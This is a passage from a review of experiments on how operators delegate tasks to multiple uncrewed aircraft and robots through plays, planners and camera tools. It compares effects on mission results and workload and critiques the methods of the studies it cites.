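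The aviators found the software's advice and solutions more useful than hindering. Strenzke relies mainly on this feedback because eight people are too few for firm statistical conclusions. But a pilot can find advice useful even if it didn't change the mission's outcome, and may also rate the software favorably to be polite to the person who built it.

A smaller experiment by Shillig and others tested how well military helicopter pilots enter orders. The pilots, who averaged 2,265 flight hours, read an instruction on one screen that named an aircraft, an action and a place, and then assigned that task to the aircraft. They did not have to fly at the same time. Because the instructions specified each task, the experiment could not test how well pilots choose which orders to give.

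### Larger orders for fighter pilots

The Munich group also tried higher levels of delegation for combat aircraft. Heilemann and colleagues review one series of experiments in which the pilot gave a single complex task to a team of up to five aircraft, and the software aboard them negotiated who would do what. This harmed situation awareness, made the aircraft harder to control and encouraged complacency. In another design, four software agents pursued the mission on their own initiative alongside the pilot, and their combined behaviour could be hard for the pilot to understand.

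Participants in the group's combat-aircraft experiments also asked to be able to assign tasks to individual aircraft, especially in quieter moments. The OPS-USERS participant who felt the need to "trick" the planner wanted something similar.

The group's later design has a central planner that accepts orders for one aircraft or for the whole team. Suppose a pilot wants photographs of an airfield protected by a radar. The pilot can order one aircraft to find the radar, a second to jam it and a third to take the photographs, but must then get the timing right. Or the pilot can order the photographs from the team, and the planner works out which supporting tasks are needed and which aircraft should do them.

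German Air Force pilots tested this design in a fast-jet simulator. Heilemann and colleagues report in their abstract that delegating tasks through the planner was faster and reduced the potential for error. Team orders had the same advantages, but in some situations pilots needed to give lower-level orders. The pilots found the concept intuitive, had high trust in the aircraft and could imagine operating such a system.

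Team orders involve fewer steps, so they naturally take less time, as with the plays in the 2009 MUSIM experiment. Less potential for error is also weaker evidence than fewer actual mistakes in a mission. The pilots' need for lower-level access is more informative, because they had the team orders available and these were not always enough. This agrees with the volunteer experiments, in which operators did best when they could revert to manual control.

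High trust is a mixed result, because the earlier team design had led to complacency.

### Pilots and gamers with the same controls

The US Air Force Research Laboratory's FLEX-IT interface (Flexible Levels of Execution, Interface Technologies) gave operators a wider range of levels, from stick-and-throttle control to spoken commands that start a whole play. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, report that 19 operators of uncrewed aircraft saw storyboards and a demonstration simulation. Their ratings and comments were favourable, particularly about moving back and forth between levels.

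The laboratory then extended the design to several aircraft and let pilots and gamers use it in 90-minute sessions. Participants thought aloud as they worked and filled in questionnaires. The results were again promising but showed that the interface needed to be more flexible and easier to use. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, add that participants wanted to combine several control modes within a single task. For example, an operator might call a play to watch a road, then steer one aircraft around a cloud by hand while the others continue the play.

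Pilots and gamers used the same controls in these sessions, which makes the results unusually relevant to comparing the two groups. But these were usability sessions, so they measured what people thought of the interface. Pilots and gamers could agree that it needed more flexibility and still differ greatly in how many targets they would find with it.

A smaller experiment timed an intermediate level that the researchers call the "noodle", in which the operator uses the stick and throttle to bend a line on the map and the aircraft later flies along it. Drawing a path usually took less than a minute. Ruff and Calhoun compared this with an estimate of how long it would take to fly the same path by hand, and calculated that drawing it took 90 per cent less attention, so a path that takes ten minutes to fly would need one minute of the operator's time. This assumes that the operator would otherwise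 have watched the aircraft continuously and can ignore it completely once the line is drawn, but an operator who expects a surprise would do neither.

Other experiments at the laboratory suggest that mixing levels of automation slows people down. Participants had to assign new photography tasks to aircraft and then find routes for those aircraft. Each step had either a low level of automation, which left the participant many choices, or a high one. Participants finished both steps faster when the two levels were similar than when one was high and the other low.

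Ruff and Calhoun attribute this to mode errors, in which people act on a wrong belief about what the automation is doing. For example, an operator who has just let the software assign the aircraft may wait for it to draw the routes as well. Their account does not identify the participants as pilots, so the results are little evidence of how professionals differ from volunteers.

The experiments' results raise a difficulty for the flexible interface that operators ask for, because someone who switches levels within a task is likely to end up with a mixture of levels. The researchers set the levels in these experiments. The risk may be smaller when operators choose the levels themselves, because people probably remember a setting better if they have just selected it.

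Another comparison was between trials in which participants could change the level of automation for analysing images and trials in which the software changed it according to their performance. Participants detected changes in another task slightly better when they controlled the level, but took slightly longer to analyse images. Choosing the level may have kept them more alert while adding a little work.

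In an early experiment, participants took longer to complete a routing task with high automation because they were checking an imperfect aid's suggestions. But after a series of correct routes, participants checked less carefully, and those with the higher level of automation tended to miss an error. Designers therefore cannot assume that high automation will save time or that operators will check it carefully.

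### Twelve vehicles and one operator in IMPACT

The laboratory's IMPACT station handles more vehicles than FLEX-IT. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) describes how one person uses plays to defend a base with a dozen simulated vehicles of different kinds. The software recommends courses of action, assigns vehicles and plans routes.

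When an operator calls a play to send a vehicle to a building, the software draws a route that avoids no-fly zones and then monitors the play's progress. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* says the software alerts the operator if the vehicle will not arrive on time. Such alerts help when a play stops working while the operator is looking elsewhere, but only if the designers anticipated the failure. For example, a check on arrival times would not reveal that traffic had left the road two cameras were watching.

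Draper and colleagues conclude that the approach supports effective management of the dozen vehicles. Heilemann and colleagues report that seven people took part in an initial evaluation. Draper and colleagues' conclusion is not accompanied by scores for a simpler station, so we cannot tell from it how much the plays contributed. The route planner, the recommendations and the alerts could also have helped.

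A fair baseline would keep those functions and remove only the plays. Otherwise the comparison would show that a station with many aids is better than one with few, but it would not isolate the value of delegation.

### Experienced operators and the camera tools

Porat and colleagues describe an Israeli programme that used only men with experience of military systems. It began by studying how operators check whether aircraft are working properly. Five operators, each with four to seven years of experience, first compared 13 readings per aircraft with a paper checklist. This took five minutes per aircraft, or about 25 minutes for a full round of five. The operators called the work exhausting and could not imagine adding a sixth aircraft.

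The researchers then put all the aircraft on one screen and used colours for warnings and faults, which cut the time to detect a fault to about five seconds. Later they gave each aircraft a single status icon on the map, and operators managed 15 to 17 aircraft. When the researchers added graphs that helped operators find the cause of a fault, the number fell to about ten because operators spent more time on diagnosis. The same five men took part throughout, at intervals of at least a month, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

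These operators supervised the health of the aircraft but did not run their missions. Running missions proved much harder in a second study, where ten experienced operators each had to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline with three aircraft. Only three operators completed the four-minute scenarios with some degree of success, and the other seven gave up before the end. Despite their years of experience, they still had trouble with three separate video pictures.

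Two aircraft worked much better when one order moved both. In the "Twin UAV" arrangement, the operator steered one camera while the second aircraft positioned itself automatically. Operators kept a moving vehicle locked in view 42 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent with a single aircraft. Without instruction, many set one camera to a wide view and the other to a close one. The comparison changed the number of aircraft as well as the automation, so the gain may come from the second viewpoint rather than the automation. Still, the result shows that professionals could make good use of a second aircraft when they didn't have to steer it separately.

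The third study compared one operator with a team. Everyone had to watch a building, report vehicles going in and out, and follow suspicious ones. In some conditions, a single operator also had tools. One moved the camera along a pattern the operator had drawn, another made it jump through a list of points, and a third coupled one aircraft to another. These tools handle much smaller tasks than a complete play.

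| Measure | 2 operators, 2 aircraft | 1 operator, 2 aircraft | 1 operator with tools, 2 aircraft | 3 operators, 3 aircraft | 1 operator with tools, 3 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles leaving that operators missed | 2% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Vehicles entering that operators missed | 3% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Vehicles reported more than once | 15% | 5% | 5% | 25% | 8% |
| Time to stabilise the mission | 10 min | 6 min | 2 min | 13 min | 3.5 min |

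With two aircraft, accuracy was about the same with or without the tools, but the tools cut the time a single operator needed to stabilise the mission from six minutes to two. The 2018 volunteers, however, did worse with camera aids, which fits the suggestion that these aids help people who already know when they need a second view.

The comparison between professionals and novices is imperfect, though, because the missions differed and the Israeli team designed its tools after watching operators struggle with this kind of work. Its operators also did the job without the tools first, so some of the four minutes they later saved may have come from knowing the task.

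The team of three did reliably better than one operator with three aircraft, but it took three times the staff to lower the share of missed vehicles from 3 to 1 per cent. It also reported a quarter of the vehicles more than once. If all eight operators served in a team of three, some must have served in more than one, so the team results would not be fully independent.

Operators working alone felt lost with four aircraft and sometimes ignored one of the video feeds. Teams of four talked constantly and produced many duplicate reports. Porat and colleagues concluded that one operator could control no more than three aircraft in these missions, even with the tools.

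The only evidence on workload is what operators said. Two people with two aircraft found the mission so calm it was boring, while a single operator found it challenging but not overloading. For practical use, Porat and colleagues now aim for two aircraft per operator, with a third when necessary.

### More aircraft without more delegation

A 2019 NASA experiment tested how professionals handle more aircraft when each one needs low-level control. For *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues recruited fifteen active-duty pilots of uncrewed aircraft, who had flown them for an average of 1,701 hours. Each pilot flew three 40-minute scenarios in busy civil airspace, with one, three and five simulated aircraft.

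For an ordinary mission, the pilot sent an aircraft to a marked place, set up a circling pattern and started a stopwatch. After four or five minutes the aircraft was free to leave, but it kept circling until the pilot gave it a new destination. The pilots also had to answer chat messages, carry out two urgent camera jobs and avoid other air traffic. A warning system signalled conflicts with colours and sounds and showed which headings and heights were safe.

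| Average result | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| Missions per aircraft | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Unnecessary circling per mission | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
| Time off course after avoiding traffic | 46 s | 60 s | 70 s |
| Conflicts in which aircraft came too close | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |

The total number of missions rose with every increase in aircraft, but by about 3.2 per added aircraft when going from one to three and only 1.7 when going from three to five. Multiplying the unnecessary circling per mission by the number of missions suggests that it took up roughly 2 per cent of the available flying time with one aircraft, 10 per cent with three and 23 per cent with five.

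Safety held up much better. When only one aircraft had a conflict, pilots responded about equally fast however many aircraft they controlled. When two had conflicts at once, pilots usually dealt with the one on their main display first, and took 30 seconds on average to move the other. Aircraft came too close three times, which is too few for a comparison. In two of those cases, the pilot had avoided the other aircraft in time but returned to course too soon.

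The alerts probably explain the difference between traffic and circling. A coloured symbol and a sound alerted the pilot to a conflict, but there was no alert when the stopwatch reached five minutes. There was also no sound when a conflict ended, so an aircraft could keep flying away from its route while its pilot worked on another aircraft. In the MAUVE experiment, too, operators caused most of the waiting time by failing to notice that an aircraft needed them. Professionals and less specialised participants look much alike in this respect.

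More delegation could remove much of this waste without sophisticated planning. The pilots wanted to enter all their routes and circling times in advance, so that each aircraft would move on by itself. With five aircraft, eliminating all the unnecessary circling would have freed enough time for three or four more missions per scenario. Monk and colleagues did not test such a function, and the estimate assumes pilots would not have created new delays by planning badly.

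The pilots said that three aircraft were about the most they could comfortably manage without more help, the same number Porat and colleagues had reached. They consistently described five as a heavy workload. About 70 per cent would have accepted automatic avoidance of threats that needed immediate action, particularly during another emergency. At a minimum, they wanted the display to switch automatically to the aircraft in danger. Overall, they wanted to give high-level orders for routine missions and to give the software more authority over a few urgent actions.

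### Outside the simulator

The US Army's DELCON demonstration used a delegation interface outside pure simulation. Such a demonstration can expose problems that may not appear in a simulator, such as a poor data link or an aircraft drifting in the wind. If an operator calls a play and a real aircraft carries it out, the parts of the system evidently work together.

A demonstration is weaker evidence about delegation than a controlled comparison, because nobody can tell how the same operator would have done with waypoints. Organisers also usually choose tasks they expect to succeed and have their specialists at hand.

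The Munich group compared two ways of directing a real reconnaissance aircraft from a ground station. In one, a guidance system led the operator through the use of the automation. In the other, the operator had free access to all the automated functions. Missions went better with the guidance system, which the researchers attribute mainly to greater flexibility and help in avoiding errors. However, operators directed only one aircraft, so they never had to leave one unattended while they dealt with another.

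## Did delegating at a higher level reduce workload?

Delegating at a higher level clearly reduces the number of commands an operator enters. Whether it also makes the job less demanding depends on how researchers measure demand, because each larger command brings some work of its own. The operator has to choose it, check what the software makes of it, and correct the result if it is wrong:

time per command = time to choose + time to enter + time to check + (chance of a correction × time to correct)

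Suppose an operator needs 90 seconds to place all the waypoints for two aircraft watching a road. Using a road-watching play instead, the operator takes 5 seconds to choose it, 10 to enter it and 20 to check the routes. One play in five also needs a one-minute correction, which adds 12 seconds on average. The play then takes an average of 47 seconds, about half as long as placing the waypoints. Utilisation calculated from logged clicks would include only the 10 seconds of entering and the 12 of correcting, so the play would appear to save about three quarters of the time.

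Workload ratings cover the whole job, so operators who spend the time they save on other tasks may rate their workload as high as before. In the 2018 MUSIM experiment, participants rated their workload about the same with plays as under manual control. They answered chat messages faster with plays, but answered fewer of them.

Such results are compatible if operators fill the time that automation frees. The research on planners suggests that they often do.

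### How often a planner asks for a decision

A planner assigns vehicles for the operator, but the operator must make a decision about each new plan it proposes. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested how much work these decisions create in OPS-USERS. They limited the planner to proposing a new schedule every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, to control the operator's workload. The testbed and intervals match those of the experiment with the "obedient" operator, so the two papers probably analyse the same missions.

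*Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) presents a follow-up to this experiment and describes the original in more detail. At each prompt, the green button lit up and a sound played. Operators could ignore the prompt, and could also open the schedule comparison at any other time.

In a ten-minute mission, a prompt every 30 seconds means up to 20 comparisons, while a prompt every 120 seconds means about five. If each comparison takes ten seconds, comparisons take up a third of the mission on the first schedule and about 8 per cent on the second. Measured utilisation also rose when the intervals were shorter, and Cummings and colleagues found that rapid replanning could raise workload enough to make the whole system perform worse.

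The operators delegated at the same level in all of these missions and never chose vehicles or drew routes, but their workload rose and fell with the number of times the planner prompted them for a decision. Changing how often the high-level system prompts for approval can therefore change the result of a comparison between delegation levels.

At least a third of operators ignored the planner's set intervals, and operators generally could not wait the full 120 seconds before looking at a new plan. About 35 per cent found the planner frustrating.

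Operators who worked with the planner had lower workload and better results than those who ignored its prompts. Cummings and colleagues conclude that operators who disregarded the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own initiative increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

The researchers controlled the intervals, so these probably caused the change in utilisation. But operators chose whether to follow the prompts, so following them may have helped, or operators who were already coping well may have been more likely to follow them. Operators who performed poorly also tended to have negative attitudes towards uncrewed aircraft, while those with video game experience tended to cooperate more with the planner and did better. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

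### Letting operators set the pace

For the follow-up, Clare and colleagues added a dial to the screen that let operators set the time between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds, or switch the prompts off. Each of 29 people flew three 15-minute missions, which started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

Operators used the dial in 62 per cent of the missions, but the average interval still varied with the starting value. It was 65 seconds when the starting value was 30 seconds, 70 when it was 45, and 102 when it was 120. The starting value had no detectable effect on how often operators opened a new plan. They seem to have had a preferred pace and kept to it regardless of the prompts.

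Utilisation, one of the two measures of workload, did not differ reliably between the three starting values. The other measure, the average self-rating, stayed between 2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale. Because fixed intervals had affected utilisation in the earlier experiment, Clare and colleagues conclude that the dial let operators moderate their own workload.

This is plausible, but the follow-up had no group with fixed prompts, and 16 of its 29 participants had already taken part in an earlier experiment with the same testbed. In 12 of the 29 missions that started at 30 seconds, the operator never touched the dial, so something else must have kept workload steady in those missions. The statistical test also treated the 87 missions as if 87 different people had flown them. It therefore didn't compare each person's workload across their own missions, which makes a small difference easier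 to miss.

Operators found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when the mission started with prompts every 30 seconds, and they destroyed the most hostile targets when it started with prompts every 45 seconds. The workload measures showed no corresponding differences. Clare and colleagues counted operators as busy when they created search tasks, identified targets, approved launches, wrote chat messages or compared schedules. They did not count the time an operator spent hearing an alert, glancing at the green button and deciding to ignore it. Thirty such interruptions in a mission could reduce performance somewhat. The three missions also used different scenarios. If one was slightly harder and the team always paired it with the same starting interval, that could explain part of the difference in performance.

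Participants who had used the testbed in an earlier experiment were slightly busier than newcomers and searched slightly more of the map. Both differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.061 and 0.052). If they are real, the extra work was useful, but a designer who aimed only for low utilisation would have treated it as a drawback.

### When there is too little to do

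Automation that works well for long periods can leave the operator bored. Christin Hart studied this risk in her 2010 MIT master's thesis, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*. She points out that real missions with uncrewed aircraft can last 8 to 12 hours and leave operators with little to do for much of that time. Her participants supervised a network of vehicles with the help of a planner, on the same kind of mission as in OPS-USERS. She made the mission long and highly automated to induce boredom.

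The missions all required little work, though some required more than others. Operators found extra things to do, and their utilisation drifted towards a similar level, well above what the missions required. Even so, they were distracted most of the time, and the share of time they gave the mission their full attention fell from hour to hour.

Boredom had mixed effects on performance. Hart's participants did better in some respects and worse in others than participants in an earlier study with a moderate workload, and she concludes that low workload does not necessarily lower performance. Operators who paid more attention performed better, especially at tracking. The best performers either concentrated intensely or stayed engaged by switching between the mission and other things.

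The extra work that operators created for themselves had mixed effects. Higher utilisation was associated with better results in searching for and destroying targets, but it interfered with the automation's tracking, perhaps because a search added to pass the time can take a vehicle away from its target. Video game experience was associated with worse results in destroying hostile targets, although it had been associated with better performance in the replanning experiment. Gamers may be better suited to short, busy sessions than to long, quiet ones.

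Low workload alone is therefore a doubtful goal for delegation. If a play saves an operator ten minutes of placing waypoints, its value depends on whether the operator spends that time watching the video, creating unnecessary searches or looking at a phone.

### Freedom to choose the level

According to delegation theory, choosing a level of control also takes work. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel and Pinciroli, 2019) offers some evidence on this from ground robots. Fourteen pairs of students used a tablet app to direct eight robots to carry two objects across a room and put them in exact positions.

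In one condition, the researchers gave each operator a fixed job and a fixed set of controls. The first operator handled transport and could only drag a picture of an object to its destination, leaving the robots to work out how to carry it. The second operator handled the final placement and could only move robots. In the other condition, both operators could use all the controls and work wherever they liked.

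Participants ranked the two conditions on each NASA-TLX scale instead of scoring them. The published totals imply that 13 of the 14 transport operators found the free condition more mentally demanding. Only five of the 14 placement operators did, and that group split evenly on which condition took more effort. Still, 25 of the 28 participants preferred the free condition. The median time to finish fell from 10.6 to 7.9 minutes, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

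The demand on transport operators probably rose because they had more work to do, rather than because choosing the level of control took effort. Under the fixed roles, they had little to do once the robots were carrying an object, and Patel and Pinciroli observed that the less busy operator was easily distracted. In the free condition, both partners worked on the whole job, and whoever finished early helped the other.

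Patel and Pinciroli likewise say that when people could choose, they still preferred to move objects during transport and robots during placement, so the only important difference was the forced division of roles. The experiment changed the level of control, the roles and the work areas together, which makes it indirect evidence about aircraft. The operators could also see the robots in the same room, whereas someone supervising aircraft has to work out the situation from a map and several cameras.

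### Estimating workload from the body

Sensors could fill some of the gaps left by clicks and questionnaires. They record continuously without interrupting the operator and can pick up the effort of watching a screen. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, part of a joint project between Oregon State University and the drone delivery company Wing, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) used sensors to study certified pilots who supervise Wing's aircraft for a living.

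This is delegation at a very high level. The software assigns the orders and flies the deliveries, while the pilots watch for crewed aircraft and bad weather. In the simulation, pilots could pause the system to stop further takeoffs. In real operations they can also order aircraft to land at once, but this happens so rarely that the researchers left it out.

Each pilot wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, glasses that tracked the eyes, a microphone, and bands that measured muscle activity in the forearms. A meter on the table measured noise. An algorithm turned these readings into estimates for seven kinds of load: cognitive, visual, speech, auditory, gross motor, fine motor and tactile. The seven estimates add up to an overall score from 0 to 100. The researchers treat a score below 20 as underload and a score of 60 or more as overload.

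Six pilots each supervised two simulated hours of deliveries. In the first hour, three had ten bases and three had 24, with about 30 aircraft in the air at a time. In the second hour, all six had 24 bases and far more aircraft. The researchers asked pilots to rate each kind of workload from 1 to 7 during the session, and made predictions with IMPRINT Pro, a program that models how people perform tasks.

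| | First hour, 10 bases | First hour, 24 bases | Second hour, 24 bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Average number of aircraft in flight | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Workload estimated from sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload rated by pilots | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Workload predicted by the model | 77.8 | 77.8 | 91.8 |

The sensors showed no change in workload when the number of aircraft more than doubled, and the pilots' own ratings even fell. These ratings are lower than they look. The researchers divided each total by the highest possible total, 49, so a pilot who gives the lowest answer to every question scores 14 out of 100, not 0. A score of 18.4 corresponds to an average answer of about 1.3 out of 7, which left almost no room for a further drop.

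The model predicted overload in every condition, although the researchers had already adjusted it to make extra aircraft less demanding. If *a* is the workload of watching one aircraft and *n* is the number of aircraft, they assumed

workload of watching = *a*(1 + 0.5 ln *n*)

Under this formula, going from 30 aircraft to 76 adds only about 17 per cent to the work of watching them. If every aircraft added the same amount, the increase would be 153 per cent. The prediction was still about three times the sensor estimate. Adams and colleagues attribute the gap to the modelling tool and the lack of good models for this kind of work. The two scales may also not match, because the model's predictions reached 119 when two crewed aircraft approached, while the sensor scale ends at 100.

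Adams and colleagues write that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more aircraft harm a pilot's performance. That is too strong a conclusion to draw from six people who all met the heavier traffic in their second hour, when practice could have hidden a rise in workload. In the first-hour group with 24 bases, the sensor estimate fell from 34 in the first quiet ten minutes to 25 in the last, a much larger change than any between 27 and 76 aircraft. Several pilots said the beginning was harder because they did not know what to expect. The pilots were also Wing employees at a Wing training site, and may have been reluctant to say that the job was too much for them.

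The evaluation suggests that one person can watch many highly automated aircraft for at least an hour without feeling or appearing overloaded. It cannot show how much of this is due to delegation, because no pilot did the same job while delegating at a lower level. Adams and colleagues planned a second phase to look for factors that do make the job harder, such as the size and geography of the delivery area.

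The pilots' response to bad weather also shows that they could miss important information even when their estimated workload was moderate. Near the end of each hour, an experimenter changed the text of the on-screen weather report, and the pilots were supposed to notice and pause the system. In the first hour, four of the six had not reacted after about two minutes, and three still had not after more than five. Some had not received clear instructions about when to expect an update, and all but one did better in the second hour. But only 3 per cent of the pilots' glances went to the weather report, and the average workload estimate from the sensors during this part of the first hour was about 28, well within the normal range.

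## Why did results differ across testbeds and scenarios?

Some results differ because the experiments gave operators different vehicles, jobs and levels of control, and so addressed different questions. In the table, a dash marks a missing number or comparison.

| Experiment | Aircraft | Participants | Levels compared | Mission result | Response to surprises | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
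| Fern and Shively, 2009 (MUSIM) | – | – | Single steps, scripts, plays | Faster firing with plays | – | Lower with plays |
| Shaw and colleagues, 2010 (MUSIM) | 3 | – | Three levels of abstraction | Best with the highest level plus manual control | Fastest with the highest level | Better with plays |
| Fern and colleagues, 2018 (MUSIM) | 3 or 5 per pair | 12 gamers | Manual control, camera aids, plays | Plays and manual control similar overall; plays faster at firing downtown | – | No difference |
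| RoboFlag, 2005 | Up to 8 robots | – | Waypoints, plays, both | Better with a flexible interface | – | – |
| Tasks or vehicles, 2014 | Several | – | Assigning each vehicle, listing tasks | Better with task lists, especially under load | – | – |
| OPS-USERS, guided planner | 3 and a boat | 31, with 9 in the main comparison | Accepting every plan, guiding the planner | More targets found with guidance | – | – |
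| OPS-USERS, adjustable formula | 3 and a boat | 30 | Fixed formula, adjustable formula | No difference overall | – | No difference |
| Ruff and colleagues, 2002 | 1, 2 or 4 | – | Manual control, approval, veto | Best with approval | – | Mixed |
| Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues, 2004 | 2 or 4 | – | Approval, veto | No difference | – | No difference, but higher with short veto times |
| MAUVE, 2005 | 4 | 12 | Manual control, timeline, advice, automatic firing | No steady trend | With 13 events, automatic firing best and advice worst | – |
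| Munich fast jet, 2021 | A team | Air force pilots | Orders to one aircraft, orders to the team | Faster ordering | – | – |
| Porat and colleagues, 2016 | 2 or 3 | 8 experienced operators | With and without camera tools | Similar accuracy, faster start | – | – |

Only the three MUSIM experiments compared plays with low-level control of the same aircraft. The accounts of the 2009 and 2010 experiments are short summaries without effect sizes, so the apparent conflict with the 2018 result could be small.

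Some of the other results do not conflict. In the 2014 experiment, performance was better when the software chose the vehicle, while in the first OPS-USERS experiment, people who corrected the software's plans did better. Both can be true if software is good at dividing up tasks and people are good at spotting what its plan has missed.

### When a play saves time

A break-even model can show how much two of the explanations, poorly fitting plays and easy manual control, might matter. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from any experiment. Suppose a play takes *c* seconds to call and check, and fits the situation with probability *f*. When it doesn't fit, the operator needs *r* seconds to repair the result. Doing the job by manual control takes *m* seconds. On average, the play saves time when

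*c* + (1 − *f*)*r* < *m*

With *c* = 5, *m* = 30 and *r* = 40, the play has to fit in more than 37.5 per cent of cases. If a repair takes 80 seconds, that threshold rises to about 69 per cent.

A repair often means doing the job by hand after all, plus some extra time *d* to notice the problem and undo the play. Then *r* = *m* + *d*, and the play saves time when

*f* > (*c* + *d*) / (*m* + *d*)

The easier the manual job, the better the play has to fit:

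| Time by manual control | Required fit if a repair adds 10 s | Required fit if a repair adds 50 s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 30 s | 0.375 | 0.69 |
| 60 s | 0.21 | 0.50 |

A play that suits the situation 60 per cent of the time would save time in a testbed where manual control takes a minute, but waste time in one where manual control takes ten seconds. Two research teams could therefore test the same play correctly and report opposite results.

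In the model, every second has equal value and the operator notices every misfit. Suppose an operator calls a play 20 times with *f* = 0.95, *c* = 5 and *r* = 40. The calls and one repair take 140 seconds, compared with 600 seconds by hand. But if the operator never notices the misfit, they spend no time repairing it, and a road may go unwatched for the rest of the mission.

The model also deals with one command at a time, so it omits the time other aircraft spend waiting while the operator repairs a play. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, including waiting times lowered the predicted number of aircraft one person could control by up to 67 per cent.

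### Did the plays fit the tasks?

A plausible explanation is that the plays fit some scenarios better than others, but the summaries of the experiments with missing and poorly fitting plays do not show how the advantage of plays shrinks as the fit gets worse.

The 2018 results only partly match the idea. Operators with plays improved most at firing on targets, which had a dedicated play, but they also marked more civilian vehicles, which no play did for them. If they marked more because the surveillance plays saved them time, a play's value depends on the whole mix of jobs in a mission.

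### How hard was manual control?

The 2018 experiment provides better evidence on this explanation, because operators used the same firing play in two settings. The play halved the time to fire downtown but saved no time on the road.

The downtown and road settings were difficult in different ways. Downtown, all the vehicles came out of one entrance, so operators marked civilian vehicles after 9 seconds on average, compared with 74 seconds on the road. But the vehicles soon disappeared among buildings and traffic, and operators hit only 40 per cent of the high-value targets, compared with 59 per cent on the road. In the model's terms, *m* was larger downtown for hitting these targets, because it was harder to bring a second camera onto them. The experimenters varied the whole setting, though, so they did not isolate the effect of manual control difficulty.

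The 2009 and 2018 results may differ for a similar reason. In 2009, calling a play and firing replaced six steps. In 2018, an operator with two cameras already on the target needed four steps to fire by hand and three with a play, including the call, so plays had less work to remove at that stage. This is an inference from comparing the two procedures, and the experiments also differed in other ways.

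Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, made a broader comparison across testbeds. They divide control into three nested loops: keeping the vehicle stable, navigating, and managing the mission and its sensors. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail too. In all the projects they compared, software handled the innermost loop. They then estimated how much automation each project had in the other two and listed the largest number of vehicles that one person controlled effectively:

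| Project | Navigation | Mission management | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft, baseline | No help | No help | 1 |
| Small aircraft with autopilot | Approval | No help | 2 |
| Small aircraft with automatic alerts | No help | Approval | 2 |
| Ruff and colleagues | Approval or veto | Approval | 4 |
| Combat aircraft, Dunlap | Approval | Approval | 4 |
| Aircraft attacking air defences | Approval | Choice of options or approval | 5 |
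| Search munitions | Automatic | Approval or veto | 8 |
| Tomahawk missiles | Automatic | Approval | 12 |
| Air traffic control | Veto | Not applicable | 11 |

"Approval" and "veto" stand for management by consent and management by exception.

The number of vehicles rises with automation, especially automation of navigation. This matters for delegation level because an operator whose software handles all the navigation gives destinations or targets instead of routes. However, the ratings mostly describe authority, and the reviewers assigned them afterwards to projects that had other purposes.

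Most of the projects also had their own simulator and mission. Missiles and search munitions fly one way at high speed, which leaves the operator little to do beyond choosing targets, so the mission rather than the automation may explain some of the large numbers. The three versions of the small-aircraft experiment allow a cleaner comparison, in which adding either an autopilot or automatic alerts raised the estimate from one aircraft to two.

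Even the counts are uncertain. For the Tomahawk experiment, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues give a maximum of 12 missiles, while Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) give 16 in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory. The figures may differ because performance held up at 12 and fell at 16. Chen and colleagues agree that one person can generally supervise fewer vehicles when each demands more manual work.

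### Could operators change the level?

The 2018 operators could return to waypoints and the OPS-USERS operators could not, but this comparison is only between testbeds.

*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* tested this explanation more directly using RoboFlag and found a benefit from the flexible interface. It is uncertain whether that benefit carries over to aircraft, since the RoboFlag operators did not have to interpret several camera pictures.

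In the break-even model, letting operators choose when to use a play raises *f*, because they can keep plays for situations where they expect them to work. It also raises *c*, because deciding takes time. The choice should therefore help most when operators can easily tell which situations suit a play. When they can't, they spend time deciding and gain little.

### Did authority change as well?

Ruff's team directly compared giving operators approval authority with giving them veto authority. Approval did better in 2002 but not in the 2004 follow-up. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite both experiments in support of approval, which makes the evidence look more consistent than it is.

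Authority is unlikely to explain why the 2009 and 2018 MUSIM results differed, because operators gave the final command to fire in both experiments. It matters more in MAUVE, where authority and advice changed together.

Operators may approve a proposal without checking it. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe an experiment by Dunlap with four, six or eight combat aircraft. The software proposed plans, which operators could accept, reject or replace. The operators got used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and at higher levels of automation the aircraft attacked more objects that were not targets.

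The same review describes a real case of veto authority. During the war in Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Operators had about 15 seconds to veto the system's decision. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues attribute the mistake to automation bias, but they also report that the displays were confusing and often wrong and that the operators lacked training. Any of these could have led to the mistake, so the case illustrates the danger of a short veto period but doesn't show that the veto arrangement alone caused the deaths.

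### Pace and practice

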